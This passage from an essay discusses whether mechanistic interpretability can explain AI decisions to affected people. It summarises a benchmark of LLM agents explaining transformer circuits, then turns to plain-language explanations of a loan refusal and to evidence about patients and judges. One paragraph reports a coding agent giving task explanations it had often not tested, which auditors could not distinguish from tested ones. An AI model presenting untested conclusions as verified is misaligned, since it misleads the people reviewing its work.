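If human labour is the obstacle, AI agents might take over some of it. Software can already search for circuits, but people still do most of the explaining of what the parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, to test whether agents can explain the parts. It contains 84 of the small InterpBench transformers, with 163 components whose roles are known. One network reads a series of letters and, after each letter, outputs the fraction so far that are "x", so the letters c, x, a produce 0, 1/2, 1/3. One of its components detects each "x", and another combines the results.

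The agent gets the circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs. It has to assign each component to one of five categories, describe it briefly, and then say what the whole circuit does. Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, observes a component's activations, proposes what the component does, and writes code to test the proposal by intervening on the component. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three times. The table shows HyVE's results with four language models.

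| Language model | Components in the right category | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Circuits whose task it identified | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components belong to the same category. An agent that always chose that category would get 44% right. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best models scored less than 0.6 on them.

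The three commercial models usually proposed explanations that fitted their observations, and most of their failures came when they tested them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half its code failed to run. Claude's experiments often tested only part of the claim, although its code nearly always ran. In a circuit that flags spam words, one agent wrongly proposed that a component combined information from earlier words, and the agent's experiment didn't test that claim.

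An agent can also get the right answer without testing it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the circuit's task as often as HyVE did, in 77% of cases. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network. A lender's auditor who read only the final explanations couldn't tell which ones the agent had tested.

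Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude described eight components correctly, and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got only one right, often because it mistook signals that merely accompany the answer for causes of it. So a high benchmark score is a poor guide to how well an agent will explain a real model.

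In all of these tests, researchers had already found the circuit, and the benchmark's circuits averaged only two components. Khan and colleagues see agents as assistants that propose explanations and design experiments, with failed tests left visible for a person to review. Such assistants could reduce the hours a trace takes, but the lender would still need someone who can tell a good experiment from a bad one.

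### Turning a circuit into a sentence

Suppose a researcher traces why the model refused the applicant and finds that features labelled "high-default districts" account for 79% of her postcode's effect on the decision. The lender could write, "We refused you because many people in your area default." This is easy to understand, but it presents part of the postcode's effect as the whole reason and omits that a researcher chose the features' label.

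The sentence also presents the area's default rate as a fact and as a reason for the refusal, when the researcher found only that the model has features that seem to respond to districts with high default rates. The rate may have changed since training, or the features may partly reflect ethnicity. A more careful version would be: "Our model seems to have treated your district as one where many people default. When we changed that part of its calculation, it approved you. We can't rule out other reasons." Unlike the sentence about the postcode across the river, this version could prompt an applicant to ask for the district's actual default rate.

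Dhar and colleagues classify circuit tracing as a "global" method, which describes a model's general behaviour, and recommend "local" methods for people who want to know about one case. That description fits older circuit studies better than attribution graphs, which explain a model's response to a single prompt. An attribution graph's scope would therefore suit a refused applicant, but the graph describes features and connections, and somebody has to decide what these mean for her.

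### Has anyone tested this on people?

There seems to be no published study in which lay people, clinicians or judges used a mechanistic explanation of a decision, although one could exist in a medical or legal journal. Khan and colleagues had two people rate the agents' descriptions, and the two mostly agreed. But the raters compared each description with a known right answer, which an applicant doesn't have.

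The closest evidence about lay people concerns information other than mechanistic explanations. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) imagines a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being cancer and highlights part of the scan. When her patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, she can't say. A circuit diagram might answer that question for a researcher, but Ankolekar doubts that more technical detail would help the patient. Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty with the health information they need, and research on medical decisions suggests that too much technical information leads patients to defer to the doctor.

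Ankolekar proposes judging an explanation by what the patient knows afterwards, such as what the system recommended, how confident it was, where it performs badly and what the alternatives are. Telling a patient these things doesn't require explaining a circuit, though mechanistic research might help developers find where a system performs badly.

Judges are in a different position because they can appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did in the Dun & Bradstreet case. But two experts could present different circuits that reproduce the same refusal equally well. The judge would then have to decide whose interventions were more convincing, and we don't know how well judges could do that.

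A useful experiment would give people a refusal that contains a planted mistake, such as the model misreading a letter. Some would get a mechanistic explanation in plain language, some a counterfactual, and some a placebo explanation. Researchers would count how many people in each group found the mistake and asked for the right evidence. They would also need to include correct refusals, to check whether any of the explanations led people to challenge them.
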